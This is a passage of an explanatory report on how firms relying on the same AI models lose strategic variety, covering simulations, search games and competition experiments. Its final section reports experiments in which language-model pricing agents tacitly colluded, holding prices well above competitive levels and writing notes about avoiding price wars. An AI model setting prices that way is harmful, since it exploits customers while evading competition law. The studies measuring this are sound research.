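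Across all settings, the AI reduced the variety of the teams' approaches during the search by an average of 25%. Teams sometimes converged on a good solution, so the loss of variety did not always hurt. But they could also settle on the leader's approach too soon, and following unsuitable advice left them fewer rounds to explore.

The AI's effect also depended on how much expertise a team had. Early on, it brought substantial gains both to teams with narrow expertise, which could explore 5 of the 20 decisions on their own, and to teams with broad expertise, which could explore 15. By the end, the teams with narrow expertise kept a small benefit, but those with broad expertise often did worse than similar teams without AI. The same AI might therefore help an industry of small firms with few specialists and harm one whose firms have large planning departments.

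Fazelpour and colleagues also tested two remedies. One was to copy a randomly chosen team from the top tenth instead of always copying the leader, but this helped only when the two halves of the problem were largely separate. The other was to tell each team which single change would help it most, given its other choices. This personalised advice improved results in a much wider range of conditions, and it preserved or slightly increased the teams' variety when they used it sparingly. It worked even better when teams focused their own efforts on the decisions the AI could not advise on.

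However, personalised advice requires a lot of information. The simulated AI had access to all 20 of a team's choices and the exact effect of each change. A version that sometimes recommended a random change did slightly worse but showed the same pattern. A firm that gives a language model one vague sentence about itself is unlikely to get such personalised advice.

The uniform adviser in the simulation also differs from a language model. It always correctly identifies the leading team, and it gives every team the same answer at any given moment. A language model may recommend a plan because it is fashionable, and its answers vary by chance. The teams in the simulation can also tell at once whether the advice will help, but a grocer may need to sign leases and wait for years to find out, so bad advice does more harm in business.

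### When conditions change

Variety might seem most valuable when conditions change, since some firms may already be doing what the new conditions reward. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci tested this idea with 100 simulated firms, each with 48 yes-or-no decisions. After 200 rounds, they changed the value of some or all decisions and ran another 200 rounds.

Each firm first looked for a single change that would improve its results. If it found none, it could consult a catalogue of up to 100 practices, each a set of choices shared by at least two of the ten leading plans. The firm compared up to ten practices and adopted the one that suited it best. The firms started out nearly identical in some runs and had little in common in others. The table shows the best result any firm found, on a scale from 0 to 1.

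| | Similar firms | Moderately varied firms | Varied firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions stay the same | 0.711 | 0.728 | 0.740 |
| A quarter of the landscape changes | 0.714 | 0.725 | 0.734 |
| The whole landscape changes | 0.716 | 0.724 | 0.732 |

The disruption helped the similar firms and hurt the varied ones. Most of the similar firms had run out of improvements, but nearly all of them could improve once the landscape changed. They each made about 24 improvements over the whole run, compared with 13 when conditions stayed the same. The varied firms had built up a more useful catalogue, so they lost more when it went out of date.

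Even so, the varied firms finished ahead in every scenario. Varied firms whose conditions changed completely still did better than firms that were alike and faced no change, so a large loss in a crisis doesn't prove that an industry would have been better off with less variety. The advantage was only about 4% when conditions stayed the same, and a score on a random landscape can't be converted into profit.

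The way firms learned from one another affected how much variety remained. During the second 200 rounds, without a disruption, the share of firms with a unique plan fell from 98% to 84% when firms copied the best performer they could see, and from about 98% to 92% when they compared practices from the catalogue. Almirall and Tucci liken reliance on a common AI source to copying a single example, but only as an analogy.

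In another test, firms had to adopt the practice most common among the leading plans. The best result fell by about 0.010, yet the firms became less alike. Two firms differed on 22.6 decisions on average, compared with 18.1 when they chose for themselves, because each dealt with the practice's poor fit in its own way. Uniform advice can therefore harm an industry without making its firms more similar, and that harm would not show up in a study that measures only similarity.

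Popularity was also a poor guide after a disruption. Immediately after a complete change, 93% of the practices in the catalogue were still common among the leaders, although adopting them worked no better than making random changes of the same size. The problem could last longer with a language model, because most of its training text would describe what worked before the change. Access to recent results might help, but only if they show how well a practice works now, not just how many firms use it.

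### Sharing the evidence but spreading the trials

Firms can share information and still preserve variety. Nakajima (2026), in *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, calculates what happens when eight searchers look for a prize in one of 16 boxes and each can open one box. Each searcher gets a separate clue that names the right box 20% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. For an industry, the boxes could be possible products, only one of which customers want.

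If each of the eight searchers follows its own clue, which is right 20% of the time, the chance that at least one finds the prize is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83.2%. Pooling the clues raises the accuracy of a single guess from 20% to 38.3%. But if all eight searchers open the same box based on that guess, the group's chance of success is only 38.3%.

| How the searchers choose | Different boxes opened, on average | Chance of finding the prize |
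|---|---|---|
| All follow the best pooled guess | 1.0 | 38.3% |
| A coordinator ignores the clues and assigns different boxes | 8.0 | 50.0% |
| Each sees the pooled clues and chooses, and joint finders split the prize | 2.7 | 59.9% |
| Each follows its own clue | 6.2 | 83.2% |
| A coordinator assigns the eight likeliest boxes | 8.0 | 85.9% |

The group does best when its searchers share their evidence but search different boxes. If even one searcher follows the pooled guess instead of its own clue, the group's chance of success falls from 83.2% to 79.1%, because the pooled guess is always a box that at least one clue already pointed to. A language model may contribute information that none of the firms has, as in the example of the 11 managers, so following it could be better for the group than following the pooled guess.

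An industry rarely has a coordinator, and rivals that agreed to divide up products or markets would probably break competition law. But a public research funder could pay for different projects, and a parent company could assign different trials to its own businesses.

A model's developer could also vary the advice. If the model sent each searcher to a random one of the eight likeliest boxes, the group would find the prize about 56% of the time (0.859 × [1 − (7/8)⁸]). This is better than giving everyone the same guess but worse than letting them follow their own clues, because several searchers would be sent to the same box by chance.

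Ordinary rewards only partly solve the problem. The 59.9% in the table assumes that searchers who open the right box split the prize equally. A patent race between equally fast firms gives each the same average reward, since each has an equal chance of winning the whole prize. Nakajima considers a rule that pays a searcher only if no other searcher finds the prize. Under that rule, once no searcher can gain by switching boxes, the eight searchers will be opening the eight most likely boxes. Nakajima acknowledges that the rule could be hard to apply, partly because searchers might collude. It would also pay two firms nothing if they found the same good product, even though customers would benefit from the competition.

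The clues themselves can become less varied before anyone acts on them. When searchers follow their own clues, their success rate falls from 83.2% to 65.5% if each has a 50% chance of repeating a common source instead of getting a separate clue, and to 20% if all of them repeat that source. A coordinator who has the same clues and spreads the trials succeeds 76.8% of the time in the first case and 57.3% in the second. Firms whose analysts all start from the same model's market summary may therefore lose much of the benefit of making their own decisions.

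These figures come from a simple problem with one prize, equally costly trials and no chance to learn from a failure before the next attempt. They also depend on the evidence being weak. As evidence becomes abundant, all the methods that use it approach certain success, and following the common guess reduces the group's chances only slightly. The loss should therefore be greatest for new products and unfamiliar markets, where evidence is scarce.

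### Accurate forecasts and untried options

Firms can also stop exploring without imitating one another. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in the same special issue as *Can AI Do Strategy?*, analyses an industry in which every firm lets its own AI agent choose its business model, defined as a set of activities and the resources they require.

Each agent has a finite catalogue of business models, though it may contain trillions. In each period, the agent forecasts how much each business model would earn over a limited number of future periods and chooses the best. It then sees the result of that choice, but not what the others would have earned, and corrects its forecasts.

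The paper proves that such an industry eventually reaches an approximate self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent makes the best choice according to its own forecasts. Those forecasts are almost exactly right about the business models it uses, but they can stay wrong forever about options it has never tried.

A two-firm example shows how this happens. Each firm can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units at a cost of 10 each, and the price is 100 minus total output, apart from random noise. Each agent initially forecasts a profit of 837 from producing 22.5 units and 778 from producing 30, so both produce 22.5. The price is usually 55, and the forecast for 22.5 units rises towards the true average of about 959. If one firm produced 30 units while the other stayed at 22.5, it would earn about 1,080 on average. But neither agent tries this, so the mistaken forecast of 778 never changes.

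An industry in this state may still look innovative, because a firm whose business model is to develop new products can keep launching them. But firms rarely adopt a business model they have never used before, even if most of the catalogue remains untried.

Each firm in the paper has a separate agent, so the paper shows lock-in rather than imitation. Separate agents may leave different options untried, and one firm might then find an option that another has overlooked. That would be much less likely if all the firms relied on a single language model that underrated that option.

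Managers can restart the search by adding a new business model to the agent's catalogue, but they may have no reason to do so. In the paper, a manager looks for a cost-saving innovation only if

ηδᵈ(2ω − 1)s/(1 − δ) > K + φ + η(1 − δᵈ)V

Here η is the chance that the search succeeds, s is the saving per period, and δ is the value today of a dollar received one period later. After a successful search, the market takes d periods to settle again, and ω is the chance that it returns to its comfortable state instead of turning fiercely competitive. K is the cost of the search (not the K in NK landscapes), φ is the expected loss from disruption or retaliation by rivals, and V is the value of carrying on as before.

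Suppose a search has a 50% chance of finding a way to save $3 million a year, and the market takes three years to settle and has an 80% chance of becoming comfortable again. Suppose also that δ is 0.9 and that K and φ total $2 million. The left side is then $6.6 million. For a grocer whose current position is worth $20 million, the right side is $4.7 million, so the search is worthwhile. If the position is worth $100 million, the right side rises to $15.6 million, and the manager rationally decides not to search.

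These figures are only illustrative, because the formula misstates the cost of disruption in two ways. It assumes the firm earns nothing while the market settles, which is probably too pessimistic. But if competition becomes fierce, it subtracts only an amount equal to the savings, although according to the text, profits would fall to almost nothing.

The paper also assumes that managers can sense that the catalogue is missing something and that AI agents can't. Some of its evidence, such as AI systems' low scores on abstract puzzles in 2023, is out of date. If agents could add options to their own catalogues, the industry might not need a manager to restart the search. The paper expects the industry to rely more on new entrants for new business models, because they have no comfortable position to protect.

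### Cheaper search and wasted trials

The simulations show what would happen if firms searched alike, but not how much language models make them do so. Fazelpour and colleagues designed their main AI adviser to give identical advice, and Almirall and Tucci chose how similar the firms were at the start. If real models narrow firms' searches less than the simulations assume, the losses will be smaller.

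Independent search also wastes effort. When Nakajima's eight searchers follow their own clues, they open 6.2 different boxes on average, so nearly two of their eight trials repeat someone else's.

A model can make up for some lost variety by making each trial cheaper. In Nakajima's example, opening the seven most likely boxes finds the prize 83.6% of the time, slightly more often than eight searchers who each follow their own clue. If every firm could afford seven trials instead of one, all eight could open the same seven boxes without lowering their chance of finding the prize. They would run 56 trials instead of 8, so the cost per trial would have to fall by about six-sevenths to keep total spending the same. That may be possible for software or advertisements, but not for opening shops. Programmers who used AI more tried more new combinations of software libraries, which fits this argument.

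A shared source can also offer ideas that a firm would never have come across. In *From Individual to Social Imitation*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) studied this with another simulation, in which firms could draw on a catalogue of common practices. Firms that adopted a practice without checking whether it suited them did no better than firms that copied one successful peer. Firms that compared several practices did better than both when their decisions were closely linked.

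Choosing carefully among one or several peers' practices worked best in 31% of the smallest problems but in only 6 to 8% of problems in the three larger sizes. In the larger problems, the catalogue offered useful combinations that a few peers could not. Firms got most of the gain by comparing about eight practices, but those that made no comparison didn't benefit. A language model might widen a grocer's search if the grocer asks for several practices from other industries and works out which would suit its own shops. A grocer that accepts the first suggestion would be more like the simulated firms that didn't compare practices.

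## Does competition push firms apart again?

Competition gives firms a reason to choose different strategies, and in theoretical models and simulated markets their strategies do diverge, though usually less than would be best for the group. But language models are much worse than people at giving a different answer when doing so is rewarded. How far real rivals diverge depends largely on what their managers can see and how much it costs to change strategy.

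### Why a shared strategy should earn little

Strategy scholars have long argued that a firm can outperform its rivals only by being different from them. In his 1996 article *What Is Strategy?*, Michael Porter described strategy as choosing to perform different activities from rivals, or similar ones in different ways. He warned that when every firm in an industry copies the same best practices, all become more efficient but customers and suppliers keep most of the gain.

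Under the resource-based view that Jay Barney set out in 1991, a resource gives a firm a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, rare, and hard to copy or replace. A commercial language model may be valuable, but any rival can subscribe to it. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* notes that much of the literature therefore looks for an advantage in what a firm combines with AI, such as its own data and routines. On this view, a grocer that only follows a popular model's advice should expect ordinary profits, and a grocer that wants higher profits has a reason to pay for its own research.

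The same paper cites 2017 work by Gans and Ryall to argue that, other things equal, firms have strong incentives not to imitate each other. If two grocers sell the same lunches, customers can use one grocer's offer to get a better deal from the other. Even firms with identical AI agents might therefore settle into separate, profitable positions that no firm gains by copying. The paper's theory allows this outcome but does not guarantee it. In its two-firm example, both firms end up producing the same quantity.

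### A game that rewards different answers

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, works out how far this incentive goes. In his model, each firm uses an AI tool to produce one answer, such as a product idea. If C firms produce the same answer, each of them earns

payoff = value of the answer / C^γ

The number γ measures how much a firm loses when rivals choose the same answer. If γ is 0, the firm loses nothing. If γ is 1, firms with the same answer split its value equally, and if γ is higher, a price war destroys part of the value. If γ is infinite, a firm earns something only if its answer is unique.

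In Raghavan's model, firms can make the tool's answers more or less varied by changing the prompt or the temperature. Raghavan represents monoculture by assuming that firms cannot change the tool's ranking of answers from most to least likely.

His simplest example has two firms and two options, worth 3 and 2. Suppose two grocers are choosing between a lunch app worth 3 and a bakery counter worth 2, and they split the value equally if they choose the same one. A grocer without rivals would always choose the app. But if both choose it, each earns 1.5, and either could earn 2 by switching to the bakery. In the equilibrium where both grocers follow the same rule, each chooses the app 80% of the time. Either option then earns a grocer 1.8 on average, since the app brings 3 × (0.2 + 0.8/2) and the bakery brings 2 × (0.8 + 0.2/2).

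| Each grocer's chance of choosing the app | Chance that both choose the same option | Average earnings of each grocer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ignoring the rival) | 100% | 1.50 |
| 80% (equilibrium) | 68% | 1.80 |
| 60% (best for the pair) | 52% | 1.90 |

The two grocers still each choose the app 80% of the time because some of what each earns from it comes at the other's expense, and neither counts that loss. Raghavan proves that, in general, answers become more varied as the number of rivals grows or crowding hurts more, but never more varied than would be best for society. With three grocers, each chooses the app 68% of the time, and the figure approaches 60% as the number of grocers grows.

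To test the theory, Raghavan used Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. An answer normally scores only if nobody else gives it, but in his main tests, players with the same answer split the point. He sampled answers from six small open models on 25 combinations of letter and category, and used a seventh model to judge whether the answers were valid.

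As the number of players grew, the equilibrium temperature, at which no player gained by changing, rose and the answers became more varied. Where this equilibrium existed, it was never above the temperature that was best for the group. On its own, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%, but Phi-3.5 had a wider range of valid answers and earned more when there were more players. When players could choose between the two models, a clear majority ended up with Phi-3.5. Competition among users could therefore reward developers for building models that differ from the market leader.

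Raghavan found something similar with four image generators that competed to match the icons of real apps. The most accurate generator did not drive out the others, and the images became more varied as the number of competitors rose.

Raghavan concludes that homogenization is unlikely to last in competitive markets. That is too confident for business strategy, because the result describes where a game settles when players know the value of every option and how many rivals they face, and executives rarely know either. The language models in the test also did not reason about their opponents, since Raghavan calculated the equilibria himself from samples of their answers.

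His experiments also suggest that rewording a prompt does little to set a firm apart. He tried 11 prompts with each model at three temperatures, and some of the prompts asked for answers nobody else would think of. The ranking of answers changed far less between prompts than between models. This makes switching models look more useful than it did from the evidence on shared mistakes. However, he had small models from 2024 name things like fish and countries, and leading models may differ less when they give business advice.

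### Copies of a model that try to differ

A grocer might tell a language model that rival grocers are asking the same question, and request a plan they won't have. The experiment by Ballestero and colleagues gives some idea of how well that would work. They distinguish primary monoculture, which is how similar models' answers are when there is no reward for matching or differing, from strategic monoculture, which is how models adjust that similarity when a reward depends on it.

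The experiment had 12 questions, such as naming a city or a colour. The 301 human participants, all in the United States, could earn a $1 bonus, while the 16 models were only told in the prompt that a reward was at stake. Each model answered each question 50 times under each of the three rules, for a total of 28,800 answers. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

| What earned the reward | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
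|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| The same answer as the other player | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| A different answer from the other player | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

Both people and models responded to the reward. But copies of a model that were supposed to differ still agreed almost twice as often as people who had no reason to differ. The models varied widely. When they were supposed to differ, copies of Gemma 3 agreed 93% of the time, about as often as under the other two rules, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time. Models that reason step by step did better on average, though even DeepSeek-R1 agreed about three times as often as people.

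The models could readily list many valid answers, and their written reasoning usually described the right approach, which was to look for an obscure one. The problem is probably that copies with the same idea of what is obscure choose the same answers. Ballestero and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, two users who send the same prompt to the same deterministic model will always get the same answer.

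Of the simple changes, using two different models reduced agreement most, from 27% to 9%. Raising the temperature to its maximum lowered agreement slightly, but this could have been chance. Setting it to the minimum clearly increased agreement. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself made little difference on average, although models without step-by-step reasoning improved. Personas modelled on 50 of the human participants brought the models closer to people, but they still did much worse. The personas did not reduce agreement between different models.

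Another method was to have the model list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random. Two copies that did this agreed 12% of the time, and two different models 4%. Copies still agreed this often partly because language models are poor at choosing at random. Two managers who each used a random-number generator to pick from the same list of 100 options would match only 1% of the time.

Choosing at random has no downside in this experiment because one city is as good as another. Most entries on a list of 100 business plans would be bad, so a grocer could sensibly choose at random only among the few best. The experiment also used models from 2025 or earlier, and the better results with step-by-step reasoning suggest that newer models may be better at making different choices from one another.

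### A freight market that spread demand out

Markets can push firms toward different choices even when their models give the same advice. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, 50 AI agents each rank three of 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days, and the highest-ranked company with spare capacity takes the load. Companies that attract too much demand raise their prices.

On the first day of the standard version, the most popular carrier was the first choice of between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the run. The three most popular carriers together received 79% of first choices on average. By the end of the month, their share had fallen to about 42%, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. In one run, the early favourite's share dropped from 74% to about 12% as its price rose to the maximum allowed.

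Most of this effect came from limited capacity. When the researchers made prices respond only a fifth as fast, the favourite carrier lost its lead more slowly but ended up with a similar share. Full carriers had to turn loads away, and those loads gave newcomers with no reviews a chance to prove themselves. But the adjustment also raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved their net gain per load.

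Showing the agents how much capacity each carrier had left avoided much of that cost. The top three carriers' final share was 29%, compared with an average of 46% over ten runs without that information. The shippers' net gain doubled because the agents never rushed to one carrier. Mixing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no clear effect, since the models from all three companies favoured the same carrier on the first day.

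The choice of model did affect how concentrated demand became. With OpenAI's and Google's models, demand became much more concentrated when agents saw more than about ten carriers, but with Anthropic's Claude it stayed spread out however many they saw.

All 50 agents used the same prompt template, so the researchers treat the first-day agreement as an upper limit. Poor choices are also unusually easy to correct in freight, because a shipper can choose again the next morning and has to try another carrier if a lorry is full. A grocer, by contrast, can open in a crowded district as long as suitable sites remain.

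### When a shared signal stops paying

In investing, a strategy can lose its value simply because many people use it. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model how fast this happens. A trading signal is a pattern that helps predict returns, and alpha is the return it brings beyond what the risk alone would justify. As more investors trade on a signal, prices adjust and the alpha shrinks. The time it takes to fall by half is

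half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which the signal would fade without AI, and δ is the extra decay from AI investors who trade on similar predictions. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of about 58 months. They then assume that 70% of institutions use AI and that the similarity of their signals is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shortens the half-life to 18 months, which implies that δ is about 0.027, more than twice θ.

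If δ is proportional to both adoption and similarity, halving either one would lengthen a signal's half-life to about 27 months. The first half of adoption therefore shortens the half-life by about 30 months, and the second half by only 9. This contradicts the paper's remark that each new adopter shortens the half-life by more than the one before.

In this model, managers may stay with the majority to protect their reputations, although falling returns should push investors to look for their own signals. When managers care enough about their reputations, institutions keep paying for AI even though the cost cancels out the marginal adopter's entire gain. Competition then removes the profit from the shared strategy without making strategies more varied.

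The paper's evidence for this is weak. It reports that institutional portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024, but both the portfolios and the hedge fund returns are simulated. The simulations match some features of real data, which shows that the theory could fit the facts but not that AI caused the changes. Profits would probably also decay more slowly outside finance, since a lunch app may stay profitable for years before enough grocers copy it.

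### Reasons to stay alike

Firms also copy their rivals to look legitimate. David Deephouse's 1999 paper *To Be Different, or to Be the Same?* weighs this benefit against the weaker direct competition a firm faces when it is different. He expected moderately different firms to do best, and his study of commercial banks supported this. Banks depend heavily on public trust, so they may do best closer to the norm than, say, restaurants would.

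If he is right, the effect of a shared model depends on how unusual a firm's strategy already is. Advice that moves an unusual bank towards the norm could help it, but the same advice could remove the few differences that set a conventional bank apart. Competition would also never make firms completely different, so some similarity between rivals does not mean that competition has failed to push them apart.

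Good advice can also keep firms on the same strategy. In the earlier example of two firms and two projects, when one firm followed the model, the other gained by departing from the model's advice only if the model was less than about 82% accurate.

### When firms are likely to move apart

A manager who doesn't know that a rival has received the same advice has no reason to choose differently. Suppose one of the two grocers thinks its rival is equally likely to choose the app or the bakery. It expects 2.25 from the app and 1.5 from the bakery, so it chooses the app. If the rival reasons the same way, each earns only 1.5. A manager can partly guard against this by describing the rival to the model from public information, asking what that firm should do, and repeating the question a few times.

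Knowing about the shared advice is not enough, though. If each grocer expects the other to choose the app, both switch to the bakery and earn 1 each, less than if they had followed the advice. Copies of a model that all look for an obscure answer have the same problem. The grocers can avoid it if one moves first and the other sees its choice. The first then builds the app and earns 3, and the second opens the bakery and earns 2.

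Seeing a rival's choice can also make firms more alike, as in an information cascade. The choice is some evidence that an option is good, but it also makes the option more crowded. Firms are more likely to move apart when they already know roughly what the options are worth, because they then learn mainly about crowding from the rival's choice. Within the limits of competition law, public notice of planned shops could help, as displaying spare capacity helped the shippers.

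To move apart again, firms that have made the same choice need to discover this quickly and be able to afford a change. Suppose both grocers have built the app and the payoffs are yearly profits. If one switches to the bakery, its profit rises from 1.5 to 2, while the other's rises from 1.5 to 3, so each would prefer the other to switch. If switching costs 3, the grocer that switches needs six years to recover the money, and each may wait for the other to do it.

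A restaurant can see a rival's new menu within days, notice within weeks whether it is losing customers, and change its own menu for little more than the cost of printing. A carmaker may learn that a competitor is planning the same van only after it has built the factory. Competition is therefore likely to separate firms fairly quickly in menus, advertisements and software features. It will do so much more slowly in factories, acquisitions and long leases, where shared mistakes cost the most.

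## What happens when models set prices and output for rival firms?

In simulated markets, firms that let the same language model set their prices often end up charging well above the competitive level. How far above depends on the model, its instructions and the data it receives. Firms' incentive to differ from their rivals doesn't always undo this convergence, because a shared high price can benefit every firm at customers' expense.

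These experiments are the best-controlled evidence on rivals that share a model. The model sets each firm's price or output directly, so the results don't depend on whether managers follow its advice.

### The competitive price

Suppose four grocers near an office sell similar coffee. Each cup costs $1 to make, and 100 people might each buy one every day. The table takes its costs and demand from a market that Lee (2026) simulated in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

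| Prices | Cups sold | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $1.33 | 25 each | $8 each |
| All charge $2.05 | 19 each | $20 each |
| One charges $1.50 and three charge $2.05 | 68 for the cheapest, 7 for each of the others | $34 for the cheapest, $8 for each of the others |

When all four grocers charge $1.33, none can earn more by changing only its own price. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium and use it as the competitive benchmark. A single owner of all four shops would charge $2.05, and 24 of the 100 people would then go without coffee, compared with 2 at the competitive price.

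When all four grocers charge $2.05, one that cuts its price to $1.50 earns an extra $14 on the first day. But if the others respond by cutting theirs and everyone ends up at $1.33, it earns $12 a day less than it did at $2.05, so a two-day price war erases the gain. Grocers that expect such a response may keep prices high without discussing them, which is known as tacit collusion. Competition law generally requires an agreement, so it is hard to apply to firms that never made one.

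### Two firms and one model

Simpler programs can reach this outcome too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that pricing programs based on Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. But such programs need long and costly training, which made some economists doubt that firms would use them.

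Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the rival was also a program.

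Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two instructions. The first repeated that profit was the goal, and the second stated that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level with both, but the first instruction led to substantially higher prices and nearly as much profit as a monopolist would earn. Agents given the first instruction could also state, when asked, that lower prices sell more. Small changes in emphasis can therefore have a large effect on customers, and a regulator would find nothing suspicious in either prompt.

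The agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars. To test this, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence warning against a price war. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average for a product that cost 1 per unit to make. This is good evidence that the warning raises prices, but such warnings explain only part of the result, since just 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original notes mentioned price wars. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts. A later version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

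### Choosing output instead of prices

In other industries, firms decide how much to produce and the market sets one price for all of them, which economists call Cournot competition. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) simulated this with GPT-4 agents that chose how much to produce and how much to invest in cutting costs.

With two equal firms, average prices over nine runs ranged from about 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level. At the extreme, the price was about double that level. (The abstract says "up to 200% above" it, but the text says 200% of it.)

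In a market of five firms, whose market shares under competition would range from 5 to 35%, average prices were 12 to 32% above the competitive level. The four largest firms produced less than they would under competition, which raised the price. The smallest produced more than it would under competition and sometimes earned over twice its competitive profit. Its small size helps explain this, because raising its output by a fifth lowers the price by only 1%, while the same percentage increase by the largest firm lowers it by 6.5%.

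All five firms used the same model, yet they did not all act alike, so a measure of similarity could miss this harm too.

The high prices were probably not mistakes, because GPT-4 found the competitive output when it played against a program that always used the competitive strategy or always made the most profitable response to the previous round. Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the agents restricted output deliberately, but they leave open whether fear of retaliation or some kind of trust kept it low. The five-firm result comes from only three runs.

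When programs of the second kind replaced GPT-4 at the two largest firms, prices fell almost to the competitive level. A regulator might therefore need to supervise only the largest firms, but such a rule would be hard to enforce in a real market where demand keeps changing.

### Markets with different models

Lee tested whether high prices survive when rivals use different models. Each market had four firms, and the models were the cheapest from four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each, for 200 rounds, and measured collusion with an index:

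index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the coffee example, an average profit of $14 would give an index of 0.5. The customer score in the table is reversed, with 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the competitive price. A market counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

| Models in the market | Average price | Collusion index | Customer score | Settled runs, out of 20 |
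|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.85 | 3 |
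| DeepSeek and GPT | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.91 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 5 |

The tendency to collude varied widely between models. Firms using Claude and Gemini earned most of what a monopolist would, while those using DeepSeek earned much less. GPT's negative index isn't evidence of hard competition, because in 14 of the 20 runs its firms' prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides.

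Using models from different developers did not reliably protect customers. The index averaged 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most collusive market was a mix of Gemini and Claude. Lee also cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) of firms choosing output. In that study, pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs from the same developer.

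Of the seven mixed markets, only the one with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. That result is tentative, because it remained significant in one statistical test but not in the main one after a correction for testing seven markets. This market also contained GPT, whose prices rarely settled, so the experiment can't show whether variety itself lowered prices. A better test would use four different models whose prices all settle when they compete against their own copies.

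Using GPT for two of the four firms was enough to stop most markets from settling. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. The GPT agents kept moving slightly towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals kept responding. One widely used model could therefore make prices unstable even for firms that don't use it.

In the first round, before any prices were visible, firms using the same model all chose the same price. Gemini firms charged 3.00 and Claude firms charged 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, the price stayed at 3.00. Each firm in those runs earned less than half its competitive profit, although the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

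Where prices did come down, the model that kept them highest did not profit most. In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek firms 1.79. That gap shifted profit from each Gemini firm to a DeepSeek firm, by about a quarter of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. The gap lasted because, after the first 30 rounds, Gemini firms responded to a new undercut with a price cut only 22% of the time. An authority that looks for the firm that gained most from high prices may therefore find one that only followed another firm's high prices.

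### Differences between the firms

Differences in what firms want and know may matter more than differences between their models. Keppo, Li and colleagues tested several kinds of difference in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent impatient by instructing it to maximise profit over a shorter period.

| Firms in the market | Price above the competitive level |
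|---|---|
| Two patient agents with the same data | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One agent on a larger model and one on a smaller model | 21% |
| One agent and one Q-learning program | 2 to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

An impatient firm cares less about a future price war, and a firm that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably punish a price cut. Differences in model size had almost no effect because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Collusion was weak with five firms, but the number of firms needed to prevent it probably depends on the model, since the four firms run by Claude in Lee's study charged over 40% more than the competitive price.

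How a firm sets up its model can matter just as much. *How language model agents reshape price competition* simulated a market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026). In one set-up, the agent chose a price every round after seeing the full record of both firms' prices. In the other, it saw only a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, gave a probability for each possible price. Customers kept 15% of the total benefit from trade when both firms used the first set-up, and 95% when both used the second.

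The main reason was the information the agent could see. In a related market, hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level, while asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Two grocers using the same model could therefore compete strongly or barely compete, depending on which records their software shows the model.

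### Rivals that use ordinary algorithms

A firm may gain from a language model even if its rival doesn't use one. Bichler and colleagues matched an agent in the second set-up against four standard learning algorithms that adjust prices based on their own results. The agent earned 71 to 72% of the two firms' combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting a rival that was still learning. Customers kept 72 to 84% of the total benefit.

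Algorithms are harder to beat when they use the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. One such algorithm earned 71% of the combined profit against an agent in the first set-up. A firm's gain from adopting a language model therefore depends on how quickly its rival learns, and may not last.

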